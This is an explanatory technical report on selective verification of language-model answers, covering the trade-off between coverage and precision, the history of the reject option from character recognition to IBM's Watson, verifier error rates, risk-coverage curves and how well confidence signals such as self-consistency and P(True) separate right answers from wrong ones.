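# Selective verification of language-model answers: flagging some answers as verified, and what it costs in coverage

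## What does it mean to mark only some answers as verified?

In selective verification, a question-answering system labels each answer as verified or unverified, depending on whether it passed a check. The check can be a second language model reading the reasoning, a computer program, a vote among repeated attempts or a comparison with a source document. A strict check verifies few answers, nearly all of them correct, while a looser check verifies more answers but lets through more errors. Machine learning researchers have studied this tradeoff since the 1950s, first as the "reject option" and later as *selective prediction*, in which a system may decline to make a prediction for some inputs.

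For example, a system might answer 100 questions and mark 40 of its answers as verified. Of those 40, 39 are correct. Of the other 60, 26 are also correct. Users can't know this, but an examiner with the right answers could count them.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (flag "yes") | 39 | 1 | 40 |
| Unverified (flag "no") | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The yes/no mark is the *flag*, and the model, program or procedure that decides it is the *verifier*. A *verified answer* is one whose flag is "yes". It has passed a check but may still be wrong, as one of the 40 is. *Coverage* is the share of all questions that end with a verified answer, here 40%. *Precision* is the share of verified answers that are correct, 39 in 40 or 97.5%, and *selective risk* is the share that are wrong, 2.5%. *Recall* is the share of correct answers that are verified, 39 in 65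 or 60%. The verifier's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that it verifies, 1 in 35 or about 3%. In experiments, "correct" nearly always means that the answer matches the *answer key*, the benchmark's set of reference answers.

Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, sampled eight answers to each of 100 graduate-level science questions and kept an answer only when enough of the eight agreed. They kept answers to 35 questions (35% coverage), of which 29 were right (82.9% precision). Because only 35 answers were kept, the 95% interval for precision is wide, from 67% to 92%. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, had language models check solutions step by step. Their system certified 105 of 185 expert-level answers (57% coverage) with 91.4% precision.

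Precision needs to be reported with coverage, because a system can raise its precision by lowering its coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) point out in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that a system that rejects every input has zero risk. Scores that count both answers and abstentions can fail in the same way. *MKA* (2025) describes a weak model that earns a perfect 1 on such a score by answering one question correctly and declining all the rest, so the paper multiplies the score by coverage.

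### The predictor and the selector

The usual notation splits the system in two. A predictor *f* takes a question *x* and returns an answer *f*(*x*). A selector *g* takes the same question and returns 1 or 0. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, call *g* a "binary qualifier" for *f*: the pair returns *f*(*x*) when *g*(*x*) = 1 and "don't know" when *g*(*x*) = 0. Write *y* for the correct answer and ℓ for the loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

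coverage: φ = P(*g*(*x*) = 1)

selective risk: R = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) | *g*(*x*) = 1] = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / φ

In the example, one question in 100 is both verified and wrong, so the numerator is 0.01. Dividing by φ = 0.40 gives 0.025, the same 2.5% as before.

In this textbook version, the user sees the effect of the selector *g* but not its output. A system that flags answers shows that output by returning the pair (*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)), where *f*(*x*) is the answer and *g*(*x*) is the flag. The definitions of coverage and selective risk stay the same, because neither formula depends on what the system does with an answer when *g*(*x*) = 0.

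The notation treats *f*(*x*) as fixed, but a language model that samples its words can give different answers to the same question, and the verifier's output depends on the answer as well as the question. A "yes" therefore applies only to the answer produced on that occasion, and asking again may produce a "no". Gupta and colleagues ran their step-checking system three times over the same 100 questions and collected 105 verified answers, which came from 47 different questions. Three identical runs would have verified the same 35 questions each time.

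Many selectors start with a *confidence score*, a number meant to rise with the chance that an answer is correct. There are several ways to get one from a language model. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) includes prompts for two of them. One prompt gives the model a question and a candidate answer and asks for a whole-number percentage. The other asks whether the candidate is correct, "Yes" or "No", and the score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". A third way, *self-consistency*, is to sample several answers and use the fraction that agree, so six out of eight gives a score of 0.75. All three methods use only the model itself and don't look anything up.

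Every answer that scores at or above a *threshold* is flagged as verified. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that, for this purpose, the score only has to put answers in the right order. It doesn't need *calibration*, which means that answers given 80% are right 80% of the time. A model that gave 99% to all its right answers and 97% to all its wrong ones would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 98% would separate them perfectly. A model that gave 65% to every answer in the example above would be perfectly calibrated on those 100 questions, but its scores would be useless for choosing among them.

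Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises the selective risk too. The *risk-coverage curve* plots this risk at every level of coverage. A system that publishes only flags fixes one point on that curve for all its users.

### What happens to the other sixty answers

A system can do three things with an unverified answer, and much of the literature runs them together.

If a system verifies 40 of 100 answers, it can handle the other 60 in three ways. It can withhold them, which is called *abstention*, so that the user gets 40 answers and 60 blanks. It can show them without the flag, so that the user gets 100 answers, 40 of them marked as verified. Or it can send those questions to a stronger model or a person and return whatever comes back. Coverage and precision for the original system are 40% and 97.5% in all three cases, so a reader cannot tell from those two figures which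 design a paper means. The terminology is also ambiguous. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses "abstention" both for withholding an output and for deferring to a human expert or a more capable model. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), in which a verifier model cross-questions another model about its answer, says that answers outside the accepted group are either withheld or settled by majority vote, and it also considers escalation to a better model or to human review.

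Withholding unverified answers also withholds some correct ones, 26 in the example, and the user never sees this loss. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) measured something close to it. The paper trained models with a penalty λ for wrong answers, where a larger λ taught more caution. It then gave the problems these models declined to a model trained with no penalty. On a set of mathematics problems, the no-penalty model was right 88.5% of the time overall but only 33.6% of the time on the problems the λ = 1 model had declined, so the λ = 1 model was mostly declining the right problems. The λ = 10 model declined about a third of the whole set, and the no-penalty model was right on 75.2% of those, so most of them could have been answered correctly.

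Showing an unverified answer with its flag off keeps it available, but users may read "no" as "wrong". It seldom means that, and in the example 43% of the unverified answers are right. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates two reasons for rejecting an input. The input may be ambiguous between several labels, or it may lie in a region where the system had little or no training data. Language-model pipelines add a third reason, software failure. In 90 attempts at competition mathematics problems, the strongest configuration that Gupta and colleagues tested verified 19 answers, recorded two refusals, and ended in execution errors on the other 69 attempts.

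*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) argues that when a declined case passes to another decision maker, the output of the whole system is what matters. If R′ is the fallback's error rate on the questions it receives, the overall error is φR + (1 − φ)R′. In the example, a fallback that gets 45 of the 60 forwarded questions right brings the total to 84 correct answers out of 100. One that gets only 20 right brings it to 59, fewer than the 65 the first system got right alone. The forwarded questions are likely to be harder than average, so the fallback's score on an ordinary benchmark is a poor guide to R′.

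The designs also differ in when they decide. A system that flags answers must produce them first, but one that withholds answers or forwards questions can decide earlier and save computation. Davidov and colleagues stop a model partway through its reasoning when its estimated chance of success drops too low. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose between "self-solve" and "delegate" before it attempts the question.

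### Other meanings of "coverage"

Papers use the word "coverage" in at least three further senses, so readers comparing figures have to check which one applies. Some use it to mean recall. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026), which scores texts such as weather forecasts against a complete record of the facts, uses coverage for the share of important facts that the text included. In that sense, the system in the example has a coverage of 60%, compared with 40% under this report's definition. The difference can be much larger. A system that gets ten questions in 100 right and verifies exactly those ten has a recall of 100% and a coverage of 10%. Sedoc and colleagues considered both measures and chose to report coverage because an answer outside their accepted group goes on to further work and so isn't a missed prediction.

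In conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that often return a set of candidate answers rather than one, coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct answer. A set that lists every option on a multiple-choice test has 100% coverage but is useless. In selective prediction, coverage is the share of questions answered. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, and offer "participation" as another name for the share of questions answered. Saldivar and Slivinski use "coverage" more loosely, for the range of problems that a checking method can handle.

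### From the reject option to Watson

The reject option began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated worn or smudged type as a problem in statistical decision theory. A designer could assign a cost to each outcome and minimise the expected cost, or fix the share of characters to reject and minimise the error rate. The result, which Chow developed further in 1970, is called Chow's rule. If an error costs 1, a rejection costs *c*, and the most likely label has probability *p*, then answering costs 1 − *p* on average, so the machine should answer when *p* exceeds 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example *c* = 0.2. The machine then answers whenever *p* exceeds 0.8, and whether *p* also exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. Once the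 cost is fixed, a flag showing whether *p* is above the threshold is therefore enough to apply the rule.

It is often hard to set the penalty for abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of a self-driving car handing control back to its driver. One can instead set a ceiling on the selective risk and answer as many questions as that ceiling allows. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model. A promise of 97% precision on verified answers is an example.

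The difference between a flag and a score already mattered in practice in 1992, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated dozens of systems for reading handwritten characters. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, report that some entrants supplied a 0 or a 1 for each image, with 1 meaning "reject", while most supplied a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0. A file of confidences gave the whole curve of errors against rejections, while a file of zeros and ones gave only a single point on it. One entrant's rejections looked remarkably efficient because 90% of the rejected images carried an illegal character, entered on purpose so that each rejection would catch an "error". The same problem can arise when a verifier is judged by how bad its rejected answers are, since a worse predictor can make a selector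 look better. Geist also read 10,000 of the digits himself. He rejected 1.2% of them and made errors on 0.35% of the rest, less than a quarter of the best machine's error rate at that level of rejection. Geist and Wilkinson remark that people are happy to reject an ambiguous character but much less comfortable putting a confidence on it.

El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the field the term "selective classification" and a theory of the trade-off between risk and coverage. They showed that a learner can guarantee zero errors and still answer a guaranteed share of inputs if the true rule is one of a finite list. The learner answers only where all the rules that fit the training data agree. For linear classifiers, an infinite family, they constructed a case in which any learner that guarantees zero errors must reject every input. Geifman and El-Yaniv later applied selective classification to deep neural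 networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method held the error rate to 2% while answering almost 60% of the time. They counted an error when the right label was missing from the network's five best guesses.

The same curve had already appeared in question answering. IBM built Watson to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which a wrong response costs money, so contestants do well to stay silent when unsure. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) measures the system by its precision and by the percentage of questions it chooses to answer, and trades one for the other by moving a confidence threshold. The paper compares two hypothetical systems that would each get 40% of the questions right if they answered them all. In the first, confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so if the system answers only the 50 questions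 out of 100 it is most confident about, it gets 40 right, a precision of 80%. In the second, confidence is unrelated to correctness, and precision stays at 40% however few questions the system answers.

They also plotted human champions on the same axes. Winners of past games had typically answered 40% to 50% of the questions with 85% to 95% precision, and Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row, averaged 92% precision on 62% of the questions. These points are not quite comparable with a machine's curve, because a contestant also has to beat two rivals to the buzzer. An older IBM system, adapted to the quiz in four weeks, reached only 47% precision on the 5% of clues where it was most confident. Watson, attempting 70% of the questions, reached about 70% precision by the end of 2008 and about 85% in 2010. It beat two human champions on January 14, 2011 (Ferrucci, 2013).

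## How much coverage does high precision cost?

Three numbers determine both the coverage and the precision of a yes/no flag. Let *a* be the system's accuracy before any check, and let α and β be the verifier's recall and false acceptance rate, the shares of correct and wrong answers that it accepts. Correct answers that pass make up *a*α of all questions, and wrong answers that pass make up (1 − *a*)β. Their sum is the coverage, and precision is the correct part divided by that sum:

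coverage = *a*α + (1 − *a*)β

precision = *a*α / (*a*α + (1 − *a*)β)

Suppose a verifier accepts 60% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. If a system gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, the verifier accepts 480 of the correct answers and 4 of the 200 wrong ones. Precision is 480/484, or 99.2%, and coverage is 484/1,000, or 48.4%. With a less accurate system, the same verifier gives lower coverage and lower precision.

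| Accuracy before checking | Correct answers verified | Wrong answers verified | Coverage | Precision | Highest β that allows 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 480 | 4 | 48.4% | 99.2% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 240 | 12 | 25.2% | 95.2% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 60 | 18 | 7.8% | 76.9% | 0.07% |

The last column comes from solving the formula for β with α held at 60%. For a target precision P, β can be at most *a*α(1 − P) / ((1 − *a*)P). This limit is six times as high for the 80% system as for the 40% system, and 36 times as high as for the 10% system. Accepting more correct answers does little to raise the limit. Even a verifier that accepted every correct answer from the 40% system could accept only 0.7% of the wrong ones.

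*Odds Law* (2026) expresses the same relationship in odds. The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by α/β, which is 30 here. Odds of 4 to 1 (80%) become 120 to 1, which exceeds the 99 to 1 required for 99% precision. Odds of 1 to 9 (10%) become only 30 to 9 (about 77%).

The same arithmetic applies when a system looks for rare errors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests language models that search bibliographies for fabricated references. If 2% of references are fabricated, only 4.0% of the references GPT-5.1 flags are fabricated, roughly double the base rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash catches fewer fabrications but raises far fewer false alarms, so 9.3% of the references it flags are fabricated. Both percentages depend on how common fabrications are, but Gemini's stays higher than GPT-5.1's.

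A strict verifier can realistically accept 60% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed the verifiers that score answers during model training. One of them, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 60.8% of correct answers and 2.0% of wrong ones, although the wrong answers were synthetic and may have been easier to spot than a model's own mistakes. Another, a language model checking answers to mathematics problems, accepted 83.8% of correct answers and 33.6% of wrong ones. With the second verifier's rates, precision would be 91% for the system whose answers are correct 80% of the time, 62% for the 40% system and 22% for the 10% system.

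### Easy and hard questions

A precision figure from a benchmark therefore applies only to questions of similar difficulty. Even within one benchmark, precision can be much lower on hard questions than on average. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 questions are easy, with an 80% chance of a right answer, and 500 are hard, with a 10% chance. The verifier from the table accepts 281 answers with 96.1% precision overall. Of these, 242 are answers to easy questions and 39 are answers to hard ones. Precision on those 39 is 76.9%, which is what someone who asks only hard questions would get.

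Davidov and colleagues, whose method stops a model partway through an unpromising solution, measured this trade-off on OlympiadBench, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The model Phi-3 got 16% of the problems right when it answered all of them, and 64% of those it answered at 10% coverage. For Qwen2.5 the figures were 43% and 91%. By the formula, these figures imply that selection multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 9 for Phi-3 and 13 for Qwen2.5. With a factor of 9, Qwen2.5 would still have reached about 88%, so most of the difference in precision between the models comes from their starting accuracy. Both models lost most of their correct answers. Phi-3 kept about 6 of every 16, and Qwen2.5 kept about 9 of every 43.

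How often a verifier accepts correct and wrong answers also depends on the questions and on the system it checks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers. The models accepted a smaller share of correct answers as problems got harder. They often checked an answer by solving the problem themselves, and their own solutions were more often wrong on hard problems. How often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty, but it fell sharply as the answering model got stronger. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from stronger models tended to be internally consistent, while those from weaker models contained contradictions that a verifier could catch.

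A better answering model therefore raises *a* but may also raise β. Suppose the two answering models were 50% and 80% accurate, and the verifier accepted 90% of correct answers from each. With the two false acceptance rates above, checking would raise precision from 50% to 74% for the weaker model, but only from 80% to 81% for the stronger one. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this improvement the "verifier gain" and report that it was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family.

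### More attempts and more checks

A system can recover coverage by trying again whenever the verifier rejects an answer. If every question has a 40% chance of a right answer on each independent attempt, eight attempts with the verifier from the table raise coverage from 25.2% to 90.2%, while precision stays at 95.2%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calls this figure a "precision ceiling" because further attempts can't raise it.

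When questions differ in difficulty, retrying lowers precision. Easy questions mostly pass within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard questions, where a "yes" is less reliable. In the mixed set of 1,000 questions, eight attempts raise coverage from 28.1% to 73.6% and lower precision from 96.1% to 92.0%.

The opposite approach is to require more than one verifier to accept an answer. If two verifiers made independent errors, requiring both to accept would multiply the odds that an accepted answer is correct by 30 × 30 = 900. The 10% system would then reach 99% precision at 3.6% coverage. But verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models acting as judges were worth about two independent votes.

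A majority vote among judges can lower precision. Suppose each judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time. A third of the wrong answers are deceptive, and each judge accepts these 80% of the time and always rejects the other wrong answers. Moving from one judge to a large panel raises α, the share of correct answers accepted, from 90% to almost 100%. But it also raises β, the share of wrong answers accepted, from 27% to 33%, because the majority nearly always accepts the deceptive answers. If half the answers are correct, precision falls from 77% to 75%. Iyengar found this effect with real judges on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight judges. The effect did not appear on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.

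### The risk-coverage curve

A verifier that produces a confidence score has a different α and β at every threshold. Its risk-coverage curve shows how the share of wrong answers among those accepted changes as answers are accepted one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest. With *N* questions and no tied scores, each accepted answer adds 1/*N* to coverage (*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, 2026).

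The curve need not fall smoothly as coverage is reduced. If the third, seventh, ninth and tenth of ten ranked answers are wrong, the selective risk is zero for the first two answers, 33% for the first three, 17% for the first six, 29% for the first seven and 40% for all ten. The risk rises with each wrong answer and, after the first error, falls with each right one. In this example, reducing coverage from 60% to 30% doubles the risk.

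Because of these jumps, "coverage at 25% risk" needs a definition. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) defines it as the largest coverage at which the observed risk is within the limit, or zero if no threshold meets that limit. For the ten answers this gives 80%, even though the risk at 30% coverage is above the limit. Tied scores make the curve coarser. For example, self-consistency with eight samples can produce at most eight different scores, so thresholds can reach at most eight points on the curve, however many questions there are.

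Errors near the top of the ranking lower precision the most, because few right answers offset them. If the top-ranked answer is wrong, precision can't reach 99% until at least 99 right answers follow it. On a test of 100 questions with 65 right answers, one such error makes 99% precision impossible at any coverage, since the best possible result is 65 out of 66, or 98.5%. Ties at the top have a similar effect. If a model gives its maximum confidence to 380 right answers and 20 wrong ones, precision at the highest threshold is 95%, and the threshold can't be raised to exclude the errors.

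In bad cases, accuracy falls as confidence rises. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 85.3% on all questions but 11.3% on the tenth where it was most confident. A stricter confidence threshold would have made that system's verified answers less accurate.

Risk-coverage curves can also differ between groups of questions. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* compared languages on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. At 50% coverage, the selective risk was 8% in English and 29% in Urdu.

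### Why only the ranking matters

Recalibrating a model's scores does not change its risk-coverage curve if the answers stay in the same order, because selecting answers by threshold depends only on that order. For example, if every score is squared, a threshold of 0.64 selects the same answers that 0.80 selected before.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real selectors with an ideal one that ranks every right answer above every wrong one, like the better of the two hypothetical systems in the Watson paper. The ideal selector's precision is 100% until coverage *c* reaches the system's accuracy *a*, and *a*/*c* after that.

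They show that the shortfall from this ideal is at most the sum of five terms. The first is noise in the questions or labels that no predictor could overcome. The second is how far the predictor falls short of the best possible one. The third is ranking error, when the selector accepts answers that are less likely to be right than some it rejects. The fourth comes from the limited size of the test sample, and the fifth from practical problems such as imperfect training or a change in the type of question. The terms interact, so improving the predictor may also improve the ranking.

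Rabanser and Papernot applied this analysis to Gemma 3 language models answering multiple-choice questions. They measured the shortfall as an area, averaged over all levels of coverage. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, the shortfall was 0.107 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter model. For the smaller model, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. They attribute this difference to noise, but they sorted the questions by how well people and models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also contained harder questions.

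They also tested temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It can change the order of the answers slightly when there are more than two options, but on Gemma 3 it improved calibration and left the shortfall unchanged. Averaging five separately fine-tuned copies of the model reduced the shortfall because it changed which answers ranked highest. Some calibration methods can make selection worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives all the scores in a range the same value, which removes the order within that range.

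### Choosing a threshold from costs

The curve shows which combinations of risk and coverage are available. Chow's rule picks one of them from the cost of a wrong answer and the cost of declining. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies it to a language-model agent that answers questions from medical databases. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and declining an answerable question earns nothing. If *p* is the probability that the answer is right, then answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average. That is at least zero when

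*p* ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, 80% when the penalty is four times the reward, and 95% when it is 19 times the reward.

This threshold is a minimum for each answer, so the average precision above it is higher. Suppose a system's probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between 50% and 100%. A threshold of 80% then gives 40% coverage and 90% precision. Aiming for 90% precision here means treating an error as four times as bad as a right answer is good. Raising the threshold to 90% would halve coverage and isn't needed to reach that precision. Answers just above the 80% threshold are wrong about one time in five, though they get the same flag as the safest ones.

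Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate at each threshold. In the example, lowering the threshold from 80% to 79% verifies the answers to another 2% of the questions. About 20.5% of those answers are wrong, so the share of all questions with a wrong answer marked as verified rises by 0.41 percentage points. Adding up these increases from the highest threshold down gives the total share of verified errors without an answer key.

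Both results depend on accurate probabilities, so calibration matters for them even though it makes no difference to the curve. The clinical system calibrates its scores before applying the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Stating the threshold in a prompt is not a reliable substitute for applying it to a score, since the models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) barely changed how often they abstained when the stated threshold rose.

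Poorly chosen penalties can also make Chow's rule useless. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), which studies the checking of scientific claims, penalizes endorsing an unsupported claim more than rejecting a supported one, and does not penalize abstention. If correct answers also earn nothing, Chow's rule abstains on every claim that carries any risk of error. The paper's system avoids this by controlling coverage directly.

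### When is zero risk possible?

El-Yaniv and Wiener described an error-free learner that answers only where all the rules that fit its training data agree. It needs noise-free labels and a finite list of rules. The true rule then always fits the data, so a unanimous answer must be correct. No other learner with the same guarantee can answer more often, because where two fitting rules disagree, either could be the true one and any answer might be wrong.

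Their theorem also says how much such a learner can answer. With |F| rules on the list and *m* training examples, coverage φ satisfies

φ ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 1%, coverage is at least 92.6%. With 10,000 examples it is at least 99.3%. The guarantee of zero errors holds for any mix of questions, while the coverage guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the training examples.

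Language models don't meet these conditions. Their training and test data contain wrong labels, and a single wrong label could eliminate the true rule from the list. Gupta and Joshi cite error rates of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% for the labels in PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions marked step by step. No one knows whether any setting of a model's weights would answer every question correctly, so the list may not include the true rule at all.

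The list would also be far too long. A model's weights can take only finitely many values on a computer, so the number of rules is finite. But those weights take up billions of bits, and the bound becomes useless for much shorter lists. A list that needs 30 bits to number its entries has about a billion rules, and the theorem would require more than 740 million training examples to guarantee any coverage.

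Self-consistency accepts an answer when repeated attempts by one model agree. It resembles the unanimity rule but lacks El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee, which requires agreement among all the rules that fit the data. If the model has learned something false, eight samples can agree on the same wrong answer.

A weaker guarantee holds when the labels are noisy or the true rule is not on the list of candidate rules. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) proved in *Agnostic Selective Classification* that a learner that may abstain can, under certain conditions on the learning problem, match the best available rule on the questions it answers. The share of questions it declines shrinks as the training data grow. However, the best available rule may make mistakes, and the learner would then repeat them.

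## Which confidence signals separate right answers from wrong ones?

Researchers usually use *AUROC* to measure how well a confidence score ranks answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1 and a random one has 0.5. But AUROC counts every pair of answers equally, while a strict flag depends only on the answers with the highest scores, so a signal can have a high AUROC and still give some wrong answers top scores.

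### How the signals work

Suppose a language model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The right answer is Canberra. The signals below would each score this answer differently. The numbers are invented.

*Answer likelihood* is the probability that the model gave to its own wording. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each token a probability based on the text before it. Treat each word in the example as one token. If the first five words had a probability of 0.95 each and "Sydney" had 0.30, the whole sentence had a probability of 0.95⁵ × 0.30 = 0.23. In practice, programs add the logarithms of these probabilities. For an answer *y* of *L* tokens to a question *x*,

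summed likelihood: log *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

averaged likelihood: the same sum divided by *L*

Each extra token lowers the summed likelihood, so a long answer tends to score worse than a short one with the same meaning. Averaging reduces this bias, but an answer with a doubtful word can then score well if its other words are predictable. In the example, the average is 0.78 per word, although the only word that matters has a probability of 0.30.

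A *stated percentage* is the number the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "90%". The model generates this number as text, and it need not match any of the model's internal probabilities.

*P(True)* is the probability a model assigns to "True" rather than "False" when prompted to judge whether an answer is correct, as a share of the two words' combined probability. If "True" has a probability of 0.24 and "False" has 0.56, the score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30. This is called *self-verification* when the same model wrote the answer.

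To measure self-consistency, the program asks the question again, say ten times. If three answers are Sydney and seven are Canberra, "Sydney" scores 0.3. A system that returned the majority answer would switch to Canberra, with a score of 0.7.

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains that two answers count as having the same meaning if each implies the other, as judged by a language model trained for that task. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" fall into one group. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ. It is 0 when all the answers agree and 0.61 for the seven-to-three split. If the three dissenting answers had named three different cities, it would be 0.94, although the majority answer would still have a self-consistency of 0.7.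 Entropy describes the whole set of samples, so it gives "Sydney" and "Canberra" the same score.

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's *activations*, the thousands of numbers that each layer computes for every token. It is fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is right. Probes need access to the activations, which commercial services rarely provide.

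With a threshold of 0.7, averaged likelihood and the stated percentage would both mark "Sydney" as verified. The other signals would not, but they fail in other cases.

### Average performance

Self-consistency was the best confidence signal in a large comparison on open-weight models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) used mathematics and factual questions to test nine reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Over 36 combinations of model and question set, self-consistency with 100 samples had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.732 for a probe trained on an answer key, 0.655 for averaged likelihood and 0.635 for stated percentages.

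Sampling 100 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Zollo and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether a second answer would agree with the first. Training used five answers per question and no answer key, and the trained probe needed only one answer per question. Its AUROC was 0.708.

Self-consistency is less informative when wrong answers tend to coincide. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question. For GPT-4.1 mini, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was between 0.52 and 0.59 on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It was between 0.26 and 0.38 on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test, where wrong answers are likely to match because each question has only three wrong options.

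Some of the agreement on GPQA also came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same answer text on only 56% of 48 questions. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found correlations of 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated percentages and 0.19 for P(True), which are too close to rank the signals with so few questions.

P(True) can be much better than likelihood, but this depends on the model. Ren, Zhao and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023). Summed likelihood had an AUROC of 0.40, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Averaged likelihood had an AUROC of 0.50, and P(True) had 0.74. With OpenAI's GPT-3, the AUROC of P(True) was only 0.48.

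### Asking a model about its own answer

When models state their confidence as a percentage, the ratings often cluster near 100. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six laboratories rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one test condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated 118 of its 123 answers at 90 or more. Marking only those 118 as verified would have given a precision of 81.4%, compared with 79% for all 123. Across the six laboratories' models, 72% of wrong answers had a rating of 80 or more.

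Newer models do not always give better confidence ratings. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, but the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than older Gemini 2.5 models.

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask whether it would keep or withdraw its answer and whether it would bet on it. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* combines the two replies into a four-level score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 92.7% of all 524 questions and on 98.7% of the top-scoring 30% (about two errors in 157 answers), although a four-level score may have no threshold that selects exactly those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept almost all its answers, and those it kept were right about as often (94.3%)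 as those it withdrew (94.4%).

DeepSeek-R1, the model whose accuracy fell as its confidence rose, was correct on 98.6% of the answers it withdrew and 25.3% of those it kept. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.97, the best in the test. The scores evidently separated right answers from wrong ones, but the wrong answers tended to get the higher scores, which a small labelled test would have revealed.

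Models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer was in the model's own reply. Stated percentages were 18.1 points higher, and ratings in words, from "very low" to "very high", were 26.8 points higher on an equivalent scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, by 8 to 22 points.

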